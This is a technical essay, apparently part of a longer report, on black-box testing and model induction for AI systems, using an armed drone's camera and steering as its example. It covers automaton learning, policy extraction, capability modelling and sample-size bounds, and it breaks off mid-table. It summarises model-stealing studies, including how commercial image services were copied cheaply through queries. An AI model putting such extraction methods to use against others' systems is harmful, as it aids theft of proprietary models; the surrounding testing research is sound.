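A classifier's answer has no effect on its next input. Someone testing the drone's camera system can therefore store one frame and submit it a thousand times with different patches greyed out, and the last answer will be as informative as the first. This method stops working once the drone also steers itself, because each action then helps determine what the drone observes next. The rule that turns its current observation into its next action is called a *policy*.

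Suppose a drone films a vehicle half hidden by trees and flies straight on. A tester plays the recording to a new version of the steering software, which responds by turning left for a better view. The next recorded frame still shows the scene from the old path, so the tester can't tell what the drone would have seen from the left or how it would have responded. If the new version chooses a different action on 2% of frames, it will leave the recorded path after about 50 frames on average, which is five seconds of video at ten frames a second. After that, the footage no longer shows what the drone would have seen with the new software.

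A recording of the same version is more useful because it contains genuine pairs of observation and action, but it follows only one path. With three possible actions at each step, ten steps allow 59,049 paths.

Porter and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They would treat such a system like a medical resident, letting it use only its least risky capability in the field, under supervision, while it records what it would have done with the riskier ones. The log would show, for example, that a drone would have turned left at a group of trees, but not what it would have seen or done next.

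To follow a chain of decisions, testers have to probe the system interactively, either live or in a simulator. Each probe consists of a starting situation and a series of signals or tasks, and the output is the system's behaviour over the whole run.

### Learning a small machine exactly

If a system receives only a few kinds of signal and always responds to them in the same way, a tester may be able to recover its entire rule. The induced model is a *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as signals arrive. As *Active Learning of Upward-Closed Sets of Words* (2025) recounts, Angluin proved in 1987 that an algorithm called L* can learn the smallest correct machine by using two kinds of query:

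- A *membership query* tries one sequence of signals and gets a yes or a no.
- An *equivalence query* proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the reply must include a counterexample, meaning a sequence on which the machine and the system differ.

In an invented example, a drone's tracking unit receives V (vehicle in view) or N (nothing in view) once a second. The tester can see only whether the drone is following a vehicle at the end of a sequence. The rule, which the tester doesn't know, is that the drone starts following after two Vs in a row and stops at the first N.

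1. L* tries the empty sequence, then V, then N. The drone is not following after any of them, so L* builds a machine with one state that never follows.
2. L* proposes this machine in an equivalence query. The reply is that it is wrong, with VV as the counterexample.
3. L* adds V and VV to the sequences it examines. The drone is not following after the empty sequence or after V, so the two look alike. But one more V makes the drone follow in the second case and not in the first, so they must be different states. L* now tries every sequence with an extra V on the end.

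| Signals so far | Following now? | Following after one more V? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| V | no | yes |
| VV | yes | yes |
| N | no | no |
| VN | no | no |
| VVV | yes | yes |
| VVN | no | no |

4. Sequences with the same pair of answers count as the same state. The table has three different pairs, so the new machine has three states: no recent sighting, one sighting, and following. The last four rows show where each signal leads. For example, VVN has the same answers as the empty sequence, so an N sends a following drone back to the start.
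5. L* proposes the three-state machine, and this time the reply is that it is correct.

The tester has tried 11 of the 31 sequences that contain four signals or fewer, and now knows what the drone will do after a sequence of any length. According to *Learning automata and transducers* (2020), the method's running time is polynomial in the number of signals, the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, so it does not grow exponentially with the size of the machine.

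These methods depend on the equivalence query, which nobody can answer for a real black box, just as nobody can prove that a decision tree matches a black box on every input. *Model Learning* (2019), a survey of them, notes that the proposed machine can be checked only with an oracle, a source that can answer such a query.

*Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) gives the two main results on learning a machine from membership queries alone. Moore showed that a tester can't identify the correct machine this way in finite time. Angluin later showed that a tester can if they know how many states the machine has, but in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of states.

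Suppose the tracking unit has a fault that makes the drone stop following after twenty Vs in a row. There are 1,048,576 sequences of twenty signals, and only one of them reveals the fault. In practice, testers replace the equivalence query with a batch of tests. If they tried 1,000 random sequences of twenty signals, with V and N equally likely, they would have about one chance in a thousand of finding the fault. If they missed it, L* would stop at the three-state machine, which agrees with the drone on every sequence they tried.

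On a real mission, however, a vehicle may well stay in view for twenty seconds, and a few sequences from real flights could expose the fault at once. So even an algorithm that designs its own probes benefits from checking its result on operationally relevant inputs.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* shows that the difficulty extends beyond finite-state machines. Black-box tests cannot in general certify that a rule-like capability holds in every case, even if the tester knows that the system is a logic circuit of limited size. Finite testing is sometimes enough, however, to support claims about average performance over a family of environments.

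L* also needs a short list of signals, and it needs replies that are always correct. The drone's camera supplies an almost endless variety of images, and wind can make the same command produce different results. Someone would have to reduce the drone's world to symbols like V and N before L* could start.

### Letting the copy take the controls

Decision trees can handle measurements such as speed and angle without such a short list. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used a program called VIPER to extract trees from control policies. Extracting a tree that controls something raises a problem that doesn't arise with classifiers.

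One of their test cases was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, here for up to 200 steps. A tester could record a skilled network at this task and fit a tree to the recorded positions and pushes. If the tree agrees with the network on 99% of recorded steps and its errors are independent, it will still make at least one wrong push in about 87% of 200-step runs. A wrong push may tilt the pole further than it ever tilted in the recordings, where the tree can only extrapolate, and another wrong push makes the tilt worse.

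When a tester uses the tree to predict a whole mission, its errors build up just as they would if the tree were flying the drone, because the tester has to use each predicted action to work out the next situation. A gust of wind could also push the real drone into a situation that none of its recordings contain.

An older method called DAGGER, short for dataset aggregation, deals with this by letting the copy take the controls while the program collects data. VIPER builds on it as follows:

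1. The network controls the system for a few runs. The program records every state and the action that the network took.
2. The program draws a training sample from all the records so far, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly. It fits a tree to the sample with CART.
3. The tree controls the system for the next few runs. In every state that the tree reaches, the program also runs the network and records the action it would have taken.
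4. The program adds these records to the old ones and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

In step 3 the tree determines which states the program visits, but the network supplies every answer. So when the tree tips the pole too far, the next tree has examples of how the network would have recovered.

The preference for costly states in step 2 comes from a weight:

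weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − the lowest Q(*s*, *a*) over all actions *a*

V(*s*) is the total future reward from state *s* if the network stays in control. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total if the system first takes action *a* and the network then resumes control. Suppose V is 100 in two states. In the first, the pole is upright, and the worst push would lower the total to 98, so the weight is 2. In the second, the pole is about to fall, and the worst push would lower the total to 5, so the weight is 95. The second state will appear in the training sample almost fifty times as often as the first.

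Bastani and colleagues use an artificial corridor to show why counting disagreements is not enough. The best policy is to go left almost to the end and then turn off to collect a large reward. There is a slightly smaller reward at the right-hand end. A copy that always goes left agrees with the best policy on every step but one and earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees at nearly every step but earns almost the full reward. VIPER's weighting favors the second copy, which suits someone who needs a good controller. A tester who wants a decision model should reject both, because the first misses the turn to the large reward and the second reaches a similar score by behaving differently.

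VIPER's published results measure how well the trees perform, not how often they choose the network's action. In the video game Pong, the network worked from screen images, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten runs each. The network controlled only the first ten runs, and successive trees controlled the other 790. The final tree had 769 nodes and matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAGGER also reached 21, but with a tree of 7,967 nodes. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the VIPER tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

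Hardly anyone could follow a tree of that size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because a person cannot carry out a deep tree's computations. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. But the size needed depends heavily on the task. For cart-pole, a tree with a single question was enough for a perfect score.

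Bastani and colleagues cared less about readability than about making a controller simple enough for a computer to check by logic, so that the tree could replace the network. In a simplified version of Pong, the network and a 31-node tree both played perfectly in trials. A program for solving logical formulas then found a starting position from which the tree would lose. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. They repaired the tree by adding one rule at the top, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses.

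The original network did not fail from that starting position, although Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed from others. If the network stays in service, as it does in model induction, a proof about the tree does not apply to the network. The tester can still use a fault in the tree to help choose where to probe the network next.

VIPER also needs the network's Q values, or at least the probability the network gives to each action, from which VIPER can calculate a substitute. If a contractor releases only the chosen actions, VIPER's weighting can't be used, but DAGGER still can.

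### Learning what an agent can achieve

VIPER's trees predict one action at a time. The owner of a household robot has less use for that than for knowing whether the kitchen will be clean after the robot has tried to clean it, and what else might have happened to the kitchen. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, describe a method for learning models of this kind, called Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML). A capability in their sense is a goal that the agent can achieve, together with the conditions and the probability of each outcome. In one of their illustrations, a robot tries to clean a room when it has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger:

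- With probability 0.50, the room ends up clean and the battery is flat.
- With probability 0.25, the room ends up clean and the robot is at its charger.
- With probability 0.25, the battery is flat and the room is no cleaner.

The models use a version of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for actions, conditions and effects. The user has to supply the vocabulary as a program that translates each situation into statements like "the robot is charged".

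PCML starts with a random walk through a simulator. It treats each change it can describe in this vocabulary as something the agent might be able to bring about on request. It then builds two models, both consistent with everything observed so far. The *pessimistic* model applies each rule only in situations where PCML has seen it hold. The *optimistic* model applies each rule in every situation except those where PCML has seen a different rule hold. Every other model consistent with the observations lies between these two.

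Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a drone with a full battery can photograph a truck in clear weather but fails in fog. The pessimistic model has no rule for clear weather with a low battery, while the optimistic model allows success there. The most useful next test would put the drone in clear weather with a low battery. Another flight in clear weather with a full battery would do much less to reduce the difference between the models.

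Reaching such a situation may take a particular sequence of tasks, and there can be far too many sequences to try. PCML looks for a good one by Monte-Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It simulates sequences inside the two models and gives a higher value to those for which the models predict different outcomes. At each point *s* it picks the task *c* with the highest score:

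score(*s*, *c*) = Q(*s*, *c*) + κ × √(ln N(*s*) ÷ N(*s*, *c*))

Here Q(*s*, *c*) is the disagreement the search has found so far by choosing task *c* at point *s*, whereas in VIPER Q stands for reward. N(*s*) is how often the search has visited that point, and N(*s*, *c*) is how often it chose that task there. The second term is large for tasks the search has rarely tried, and the constant κ sets its weight. The agent does not act during this search, so PCML can discard thousands of uninformative tests without using any probes.

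The agent then carries out the chosen plan several times, and PCML updates both models with the results. PCML repeats this cycle until it runs out of time or learns nothing new for a set number of queries in a row. It then returns the pessimistic model, because that model is safer for situations PCML has not seen.

Bramblett and colleagues tested PCML on several kinds of agent. One had learned to play the cooking game Overcooked by trial and reward. Another, the language model GPT-4.1-mini, moved around a small grid with locked doors, a key and lava. In a simulated robot called SayCan, the language model Llama-3.1-8B chose which skill to use on four blocks and a cup. They also tested a conventional planning program, LAO*, and an agent that worked from images of blocks.

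Some of the learned models showed failures that an average success rate would hide. The grid agent fetched the blue key in 80% of attempts when it started in the north-west, but it failed when it started near the key in the south-west. When its goal was to reach the north-west, it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and it picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need. SayCan put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts and picked up the entire tower in 40%.

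To measure accuracy, Bramblett and colleagues ran each agent through a thousand new episodes of 10 to 30 tasks. They compared how often each outcome occurred with how often the learned model produced it, and averaged the differences. For the cleaning robot, a model with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 would have errors of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, an average of about 0.07. The baseline built its models the same way but used random sequences of 30 tasks as its tests.

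One version of PCML tracks the exact probabilities of all predicted situations during the search, and the other samples them. The sampling version's error was about 60% lower than the baseline's on the grid and about 20% lower on SayCan, whose behaviour was so erratic that each test gave PCML less information. In Overcooked the exact version did better, with an error 60% lower than the baseline's. In a simulated emergency-response task, some situations could be reached only through particular sequences of tasks, which PCML consistently found and random testing did not.

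Bramblett and colleagues limited the queries mainly by time. PCML had three hours for Overcooked, twelve for the grid and two days for everything else, but could stop early after 20 queries in a row that added nothing new. These limits do not correspond to a fixed number of queries, and one query can involve several runs of a long plan. The percentages therefore show that PCML's choice of queries produced better models, but not how many queries it would save a tester.

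The comparison also leaves out failures, which testers care about. Before scoring the models, Bramblett and colleagues removed the rules for cases where the agent failed to achieve its goal, along with goals that it never achieved. A low error therefore doesn't show that a model predicts failures well.

The pessimistic and optimistic models provably converge on the truth if PCML has sampled every possible effect and the vocabulary can express the agent's real behaviour. The first condition is hard to meet, because both models come from the same observations and can agree while missing a rare outcome. If an outcome occurs in 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 37% chance of missing it. The second condition fails if, for example, the agent responds to fog but the vocabulary has no word for it.

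### What interactive probing saves and requires

Choosing each probe in light of earlier answers does the most to reduce the number of tests. L* needed 11 sequences for the tracking unit because it skipped tests whose results could be inferred from earlier ones. Random testing does not skip such tests. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) proves that random runs will reveal all of an agent's capabilities, but only as the number of runs grows without limit.

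Interaction also lets testers collect fewer inputs beforehand. A simulator generates each new view when the drone moves, so testers don't need to film the scene from every angle. But they need a simulator that responds as the real world would, which can be harder to obtain than footage.

Testers also need to be able to reset the system. Every membership query in L* starts from the same initial state, so the tester must return the system to that state each time. VIPER also needs fresh runs, and it lets unfinished trees control the system, which would be reckless with a real armed drone. PCML requires a simulator that can return to any situation it has already visited. Suppose a drone takes 200 steps to reach a bridge, and the tester wants to compare five different orders there. Saving the simulator's state at the bridge lets the tester simulate the approach once instead of five times, which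 takes 200 steps instead of 1,000. It also ensures that all five orders are tested from the same situation, since chance events could make repeated approaches end differently.

A live test can't meet that requirement, because the battery has drained, the wind has changed and the truck has driven away. Even in a simulator, if the agent remembers the previous attempt, the tester has to restore its memory as well as the scene. Otherwise the second run will measure how the agent behaves after a first run. To limit live flights, the tester could search in the simulator for the few situations in which the remaining models disagree and recreate only those with the real drone.

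## How many inputs does it take?

A tester needs inputs both to fit the induced model and to check how well the finished model agrees with the system, so there is no single number for the "large quantities" of inputs that Porter and colleagues had in mind. Checking needs far fewer inputs than fitting, at least in theory, and the number it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the system is.

### Checking an induced model

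Suppose the drone's tester has grown a tree and wants to know its fidelity across real operations. The tester draws *n* fresh frames at random from those operations, runs each one through both the camera system and the tree, and counts the agreements. The share of agreements estimates the true fidelity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

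chance that the estimate is off by ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2*n*ε²)

The tester chooses a margin, ε, and an acceptable risk, δ, of missing it. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to 3.689 ÷ 0.0002, or 18,445 inputs. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, a margin of half a point would take four times as many inputs, and one of five points would take only 738. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), a study of copied networks, measured agreement on 10,000 test inputs, which gives a margin of about 1.4 points.

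Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true fidelity is, so the sample size it gives is conservative. If the fidelity is around 96%, the approximation pollsters use for percentages gives a margin of error of one percentage point with about 1,500 inputs.

The tester also needs fewer inputs if the test finds no disagreements. A tree that disagrees with the system on 0.1% of inputs has a 0.999ⁿ chance of agreeing with it on all *n* inputs tested. That chance falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995, so a tester who finds no disagreements in 2,995 inputs can claim with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 0.1%. A single disagreement would invalidate that claim, and a plan that allows for one needs about 4,700 inputs.

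All of this assumes that the tester chose the tree before looking at the checking frames. If they try ten trees on the same frames and keep the best, its score will probably be partly due to luck. They would need 29,958 frames for all ten estimates to be within one point at once.

The frames must also be independent draws from the operational distribution, the mix of situations the system meets in use. At ten frames a second, 18,445 frames make up about 31 minutes of video. One flight on a sunny afternoon could supply them all, and the tester would learn nothing about fog. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so the number of separate flights matters more than the number of frames.

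### Fitting one

A tree-growing program picks one tree from an enormous number of candidates, so some bad ones will match a small sample by luck. The number of probes needed to rule this out depends on the number of candidates.

In this example, a tree has at most five questions on any path, and each question concerns one of 30 yes-or-no factors. A full tree of this depth has 31 questions and 32 leaves. Each leaf can hold either of two outputs, so there are at most *T* = 30³¹ × 2³² trees, or about 2.7 × 10⁵⁵.

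Suppose first that some tree matches the system exactly, and that the program returns a tree that agrees with the system on all *n* probes. A bad tree, one that disagrees on more than a share ε of operational inputs, survives *n* random probes with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−ε*n*). There are at most *T* bad trees, so the chance that any of them survives is at most *T* × exp(−ε*n*). Keeping that below δ requires

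*n* ≥ (ln *T* + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

The logarithm shrinks *T* to 127.6. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the tester needs about 13,100 probes.

Usually no tree matches exactly, since a camera system responds to far more than 30 yes-or-no conditions. Every tree then disagrees with the system somewhere, and the program has to compare rates of disagreement. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all the trees at once gives

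*n* ≥ (ln *T* + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ (2ε²)

or about 657,000 probes. With that many, the measured disagreement of every possible tree is within one percentage point of its true value. The tree that measures best is therefore at most two points worse than the best tree there is. To get within one point of the best, the tester would need about 2.6 million.

| Questions on the longest path | Questions in the full tree | Probes if some tree matches exactly | Probes if none does |
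|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3,200 | 165,000 |
| 5 | 31 | 13,100 | 657,000 |
| 6 | 63 | 26,200 | 1,312,000 |

Each extra level of the tree roughly doubles the number of probes needed, but going from 30 factors to 60 raises it only from 13,100 to about 15,200. So a tester can record many conditions as long as the tree stays small, which it must anyway for people to be able to read it.

These numbers are enough for even the worst system anyone could build from such factors, so a real one may take far fewer probes. They hold only when the probes are drawn at random from the operational distribution, so a tree fitted to summer footage comes with no guarantee for winter. A greedy program may also miss the best tree, however many probes it has.

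A tester can avoid the larger figures by giving up the guarantee at the fitting stage. They might grow a tree from 5,000 frames and check it on 18,445 fresh ones. If the tree agrees with the system on 97% of those, its true fidelity is within one percentage point of 97%, at 95% confidence, however the tree was built. The tree may be poor, but the tester is unlikely to mistake a poor tree for a good one.

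### Rare conditions

Suppose one in every 500 recorded frames shows snow. A tree that is wrong about every snowy frame loses only 0.2 points of fidelity, well within the one-point margin, so the tester has to check snow separately. About 300 snowy frames would be enough for a useful claim, since agreement on all of 299 frames puts the disagreement rate in snow below 1% with 95% confidence.

Collecting 300 snowy frames takes 150,000 recordings on average, and about 165,000 if the tester wants to be 95% sure of getting 300. Combinations of conditions take even more. If one snowy frame in 100 also contains a vehicle under camouflage netting, collecting 300 frames with both takes 15 million recordings on average.

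The tester needs far fewer frames if they can fly on snowy days. They can then judge snow from the 300 frames alone, and give those frames a combined weight of one in 500 when calculating overall fidelity. But this only works for conditions that somebody has thought of and can find or stage. A random sample of 1,500 recordings has a 95% chance of including at least one example of an unsuspected one-in-500 condition, but the tester might well not notice it.

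### Is it cheaper than direct testing?

The alternative is to run the system in every condition and count its errors. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one condition is below 1%, a tester needs 299 error-free inputs, or 299,000 for 1,000 conditions. Each of these claims carries a 5% risk of being wrong, so to be 95% confident in all 1,000 at once, the tester would need 986 error-free inputs per condition.

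Model induction needs 13,100 probes if a small tree matches the system exactly, which is less than a twentieth of 299,000, but 657,000 if no tree does, which is more than twice as many. On these bounds, it saves inputs only when a simple model describes the system well.

The comparison also overstates the advantage of model induction, because the fitting bound limits only the average disagreement. If the tester wants the same assurance about the tree in each of the 1,000 conditions, they need 299 agreements in each, or 299,000 again. The saving depends on treating most differences between conditions as irrelevant. Thirty yes-or-no factors have more than a billion combinations, but the tree sorts them into at most 32 groups. Getting 299 agreements in each group takes at most 9,568 inputs. But if the tree has wrongly grouped cloudy frames with clear ones, and clear frames are far more common,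 the 299 inputs for that group may include hardly any cloudy frames.

Direct testing becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows, though. Testing the 387 million combinations of weather and terrain calculated earlier would take about 116 billion inputs. Unlike model induction, direct testing also needs a task label for every input. But model induction only shows how the system behaves, so the tester still has to work out where that behaviour is wrong. Sometimes a rule makes the error obvious, as when a tree predicts "car" for every long vehicle without a shadow.

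### What copying experiments took

Most measured counts come from studies in which researchers train one model to copy another from its answers. Some study the theft of commercial models, and others want a smaller version of a model they already own. The copies are usually neural networks that people can't read, so the counts indicate how much data it takes to capture a system's behaviour, not how much a small decision tree would need.

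In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues copied a network that sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten categories. Fidelity was 53.6% after 250 probes, 74.0% after 1,000 and 87.4% after 4,000, so each fourfold increase in probes roughly halved the disagreement. The same happened with a network that read house numbers from the SVHN collection, where disagreement fell from 20.5% to 10.1% and then 5.3%. If that trend continued, reducing it to 1% would take about 112,000 probes.

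They then tried a method called MixMatch, which also learns from photographs that nobody has run through the system, partly by guessing their labels. With only 250 probes, it reached a higher fidelity on CIFAR-10 than the first method had with 4,000, but it had all 50,000 training photographs to work with. Needing fewer probes saves a lot of money for a thief who pays for each answer. It helps a tester very little, because testers can usually run the system as often as they like but are short of photographs.

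A copy can also be trained without photographs. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to make artificial images on which the copy and the system disagreed as much as possible, while the copy learned to match the system. For house numbers, the copy reached 95.2% accuracy after 2 million probes, compared with the system's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, the copy was still well short of the system's 95.5% after 20 million probes. These totals exclude the probes used to tune the method.

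| How the CIFAR-10 copy was made | Probes | Real photographs | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From probed photographs only | 4,000 | 4,000 | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| With MixMatch | 250 | 50,000 | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| With MixMatch | 4,000 | 50,000 | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| From generated images | 20 million | none | 88.1% | not reported |

The last row comes from a different pair of networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that real, relevant inputs can replace a very large number of artificial ones.

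Truong and colleagues also measured how much the relevance of the inputs matters. When they probed the CIFAR-10 system with photographs from CIFAR-100, a closely related collection, the copy reached 93.5% accuracy. With pictures of house numbers it reached at most 66.6%, and with handwritten digits at most 37.2%. The house-number system was much easier to copy, and even random noise produced a copy with over 84% accuracy. So the harder the task, the less a tester can make up for irrelevant inputs by using more of them.

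*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) appears to contradict this. It reports that random images from a different distribution produced a good copy, and that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service cost as little as $30. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the method takes thousands of probes where the generator methods take millions. But *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the probes as a subset of ImageNet, a huge and varied collection of ordinary photographs, which has more in common with most photographic tasks than house numbers or digits do.

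*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) reports that adding ImageNet pictures to relevant ones helped significantly when the copier had few relevant images, and less when it had many. By the same logic, stock photographs of roads might usefully supplement a small set of drone frames, but they would add little to a large one.

Generators need fewer probes than they did in 2020, but they still need millions. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes one that matched an earlier method's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 2.43 million probes, 75.7% fewer than the earlier method used. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was only 19.8%. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million probes. In *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024), neither accuracy nor fidelity on CIFAR-10 improved much beyond 10 million probes.

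*SoK* (2026), a review of this field, does not rank methods across papers, because many comparisons change several things at once. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of probes instead of reporting only the final score. Testers could do the same with their own system, and the point where the curve flattens would be a better guide to how many inputs they need than any figure from another system.

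### When more inputs stop helping

A flat curve doesn't always mean the copy is good. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures of clothing, then tried to copy one using the same data and procedure. The copies agreed with the original on only about 93.4% of test pictures. Giving them the same starting weights and showing them the data in the same order raised this to just 93.7%, because the graphics chips introduced small random differences. On random noise, they agreed only 60% to 66% of the time.

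Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested whether more data would close the gap between a copy and its original. It did for a small network that read handwritten digits. Given 60,000 digits and up to 697,932 other handwritten characters, the copy agreed with the original on over 99% of test images. For a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, adding artificial images helped only modestly, and agreement stayed below 80% even though the copy had the same design as the original. When they copied a group of five networks, they tried many ways of varying the images, and the best gave 86% agreement.

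They concluded that a shortage of outputs was very unlikely to be the main obstacle. The copies often failed to match the original even on the images used to fit them. In one experiment, agreement on those images was 79.0% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. It approached 100% only when the copy's starting weights were close to the original's, which a tester can't arrange with a black box. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the amount of data across several collections and also found that fidelity on test images was always below 100%.

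Before collecting more frames, a tester should check how well the induced model matches the system on the frames used to fit it. If it matches well on those but poorly on new ones, more frames should help. If it matches poorly on both, the tester probably needs a more complex model or a better program to fit it.

If a system's answers vary at random from run to run, no induced model can reliably predict every answer. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* studies networks of this kind. If such a system answers "truck" on 90% of runs with a given frame, the best possible induced model always answers "truck" and still agrees with only 90% of runs. The study estimates this limit by submitting the same input repeatedly, which takes more probes but no new inputs.

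### Choosing inputs instead of collecting more

The bounds for fitting assume random inputs, but testers who can choose their inputs often need far fewer. Suppose the camera system outputs "truck" in good visibility and switches to "car" when visibility falls below some threshold between 0 and 10,000 metres. A tester with a simulator can try 5,000 metres, use the output to rule out half the range, and repeat. Ten inputs locate the threshold to within ten metres. With random visibilities, it takes 299 inputs to be 95% sure that at least one falls in the 100 metres just above the threshold.

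But the halving method assumes there is only one switch. If the system also fails in a narrow band around 8,000 metres, the ten probes may never go near it, whereas 299 random ones probably would.

The largest savings in the literature rest on similar assumptions. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen queries can exactly recover a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. For some ways of measuring distance, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* puts the number at one more than the number of inputs, so 31 queries would be enough for 30 inputs. However, these are counterfactual queries, which return the nearest input that would get a different answer, and a camera system doesn't offer them. For many other types of model, nobody has worked out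 how many queries exact recovery takes.

Bastani and colleagues used artificial patients to make up for a shortage of real ones when they extracted trees from the diabetes forest. At 1,000 artificial patients per node, a 31-node tree takes about 31,000 probes. For the cart-pole task, which has only four inputs, 200 probes per node were enough. This approach is harder to use with drone footage, because a computer can generate rows of a table far more easily than realistic video.

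An induced model can also guide the choice of probes. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) looked for violations of monotonicity, where a better application gets a worse answer, such as a smaller loan for someone with a longer work contract. They grew a decision tree from a system's answers, used a logic solver to find a pair of applicants that violated monotonicity in the tree, and tried that pair on the real system. If the system treated the pair correctly, they added its answers to the data and grew a new tree. On 90 models, this method could find violations more effectively and efficiently than random testing with evenly spread inputs. But if the tree has no violations, the solver can't find a pair to test, even though the system may have some.

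Combinatorial designs try to cover combinations of conditions evenly. Thirty yes-or-no factors have 1,740 possible pairs of settings, such as "fog, no shadow", and eight well-designed inputs can include them all. Eight inputs are too few to fit a tree with 32 leaves, whose rules may depend on five factors at once. But if the tester sets each factor by tossing a coin, 578 inputs have a 95% chance of including every combination of five. Every leaf would then get at least one input, though one per leaf isn't enough to locate the boundaries between leaves.

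Coverage can matter more than the number of inputs. Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares two sets of satellite images used to train programs that detect aeroplanes. The set from southern California had 21,151 images and the one from northern California had 10,849. A model trained on the southern set did worse when moved to the north, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did not do worse when moved to the south. About 12% of the pairs of image features in the northern set were missing from the southern set, while only 2% of the southern set's pairs were missing from the northern set. This is a single comparison, and Kuhn lists further studies only as planned.

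Combinatorial designs also fail when the listed factors aren't the ones that matter. Rihani (2026), in *Reverse N-Wise Output-Oriented Testing for AI/ML and Quantum Computing Systems*, planted eight faults in a program that predicts people's income. A design of 25 inputs covering every pair of settings found three of them, 25 random inputs found two, and 189 random inputs found six. Rihani then designed 189 tests to cover combinations of *outputs*, such as low confidence together with a bias towards younger people, and found all eight. But finding an input that produced each desired combination took about 150 runs of the program, so the 189 tests required about 28,000 runs. The comparison with 189 random inputs is therefore rather unfair, and it rests on one dataset and on faults that Rihani chose.

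When tests are slow or expensive to run, a tester can skip those whose results seem predictable. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this for an aircraft autopilot and other systems. Each test returns a score, which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. After some initial runs, the program predicts the score of each new test. If the prediction is 8 and the typical error is 2, the result should lie between 6 and 10, so the program records a pass without running the test. If the prediction is −1, the result could be anywhere from −3 to 1, so the program runs the test and updates its predictions.

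The rules learned from these results predicted passes and failures with an average accuracy of 83%, significantly better than rules learned from random testing, but about one prediction in six was still wrong. The method also relies on an average error, and a system may be far less predictable than average in an unusual part of its operational space. If the program confidently but wrongly predicts a pass there, it skips the run that would have exposed the mistake.

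In the worst case, no way of choosing probes helps. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small networks give an unusual answer only in a tiny part of the input space, and their answers elsewhere give no clue to where that part is. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, exactly copying a network with 12 hidden units can take on the order of 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, probes.

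## What makes an input valid and relevant, and where can testers get it?

The sample sizes worked out so far hold only for probes from situations a system encounters in use. A tester who runs short of these can always find other inputs, such as footage from another camera or altered copies of existing frames, and the system will produce an output for almost anything it is given. But a model induced from the wrong inputs describes behaviour that nobody will see in use.

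Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast learned classifiers with ordinary software. A square-root function should raise an error when it receives a negative number, but a learned classifier accepts any input of the right dimensions. A program that sorts photographs of animals will therefore label a car as some kind of animal. The tester gets no warning and records the meaningless answer in the table with the others.

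Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can recognise it as part of the system's subject matter and confidently label it. Even an obviously fake photograph of a dog can be valid, because it may still be recognisable as an animal. This definition suits people who need a correct answer to mark each test against. It fits model induction less well, because predicting the drone's behaviour requires frames like those its camera will film. The definition would accept a frame in which LIME has greyed out half the background, since anyone can still see the truck, even though the drone will never film such a frame. It would also exclude frames of fog too thick for a human to identify the vehicle, though the drone's camera may supply thousands of them.

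| Probe for the camera system | Valid? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy frame of a truck from the drone's own camera | yes | yes |
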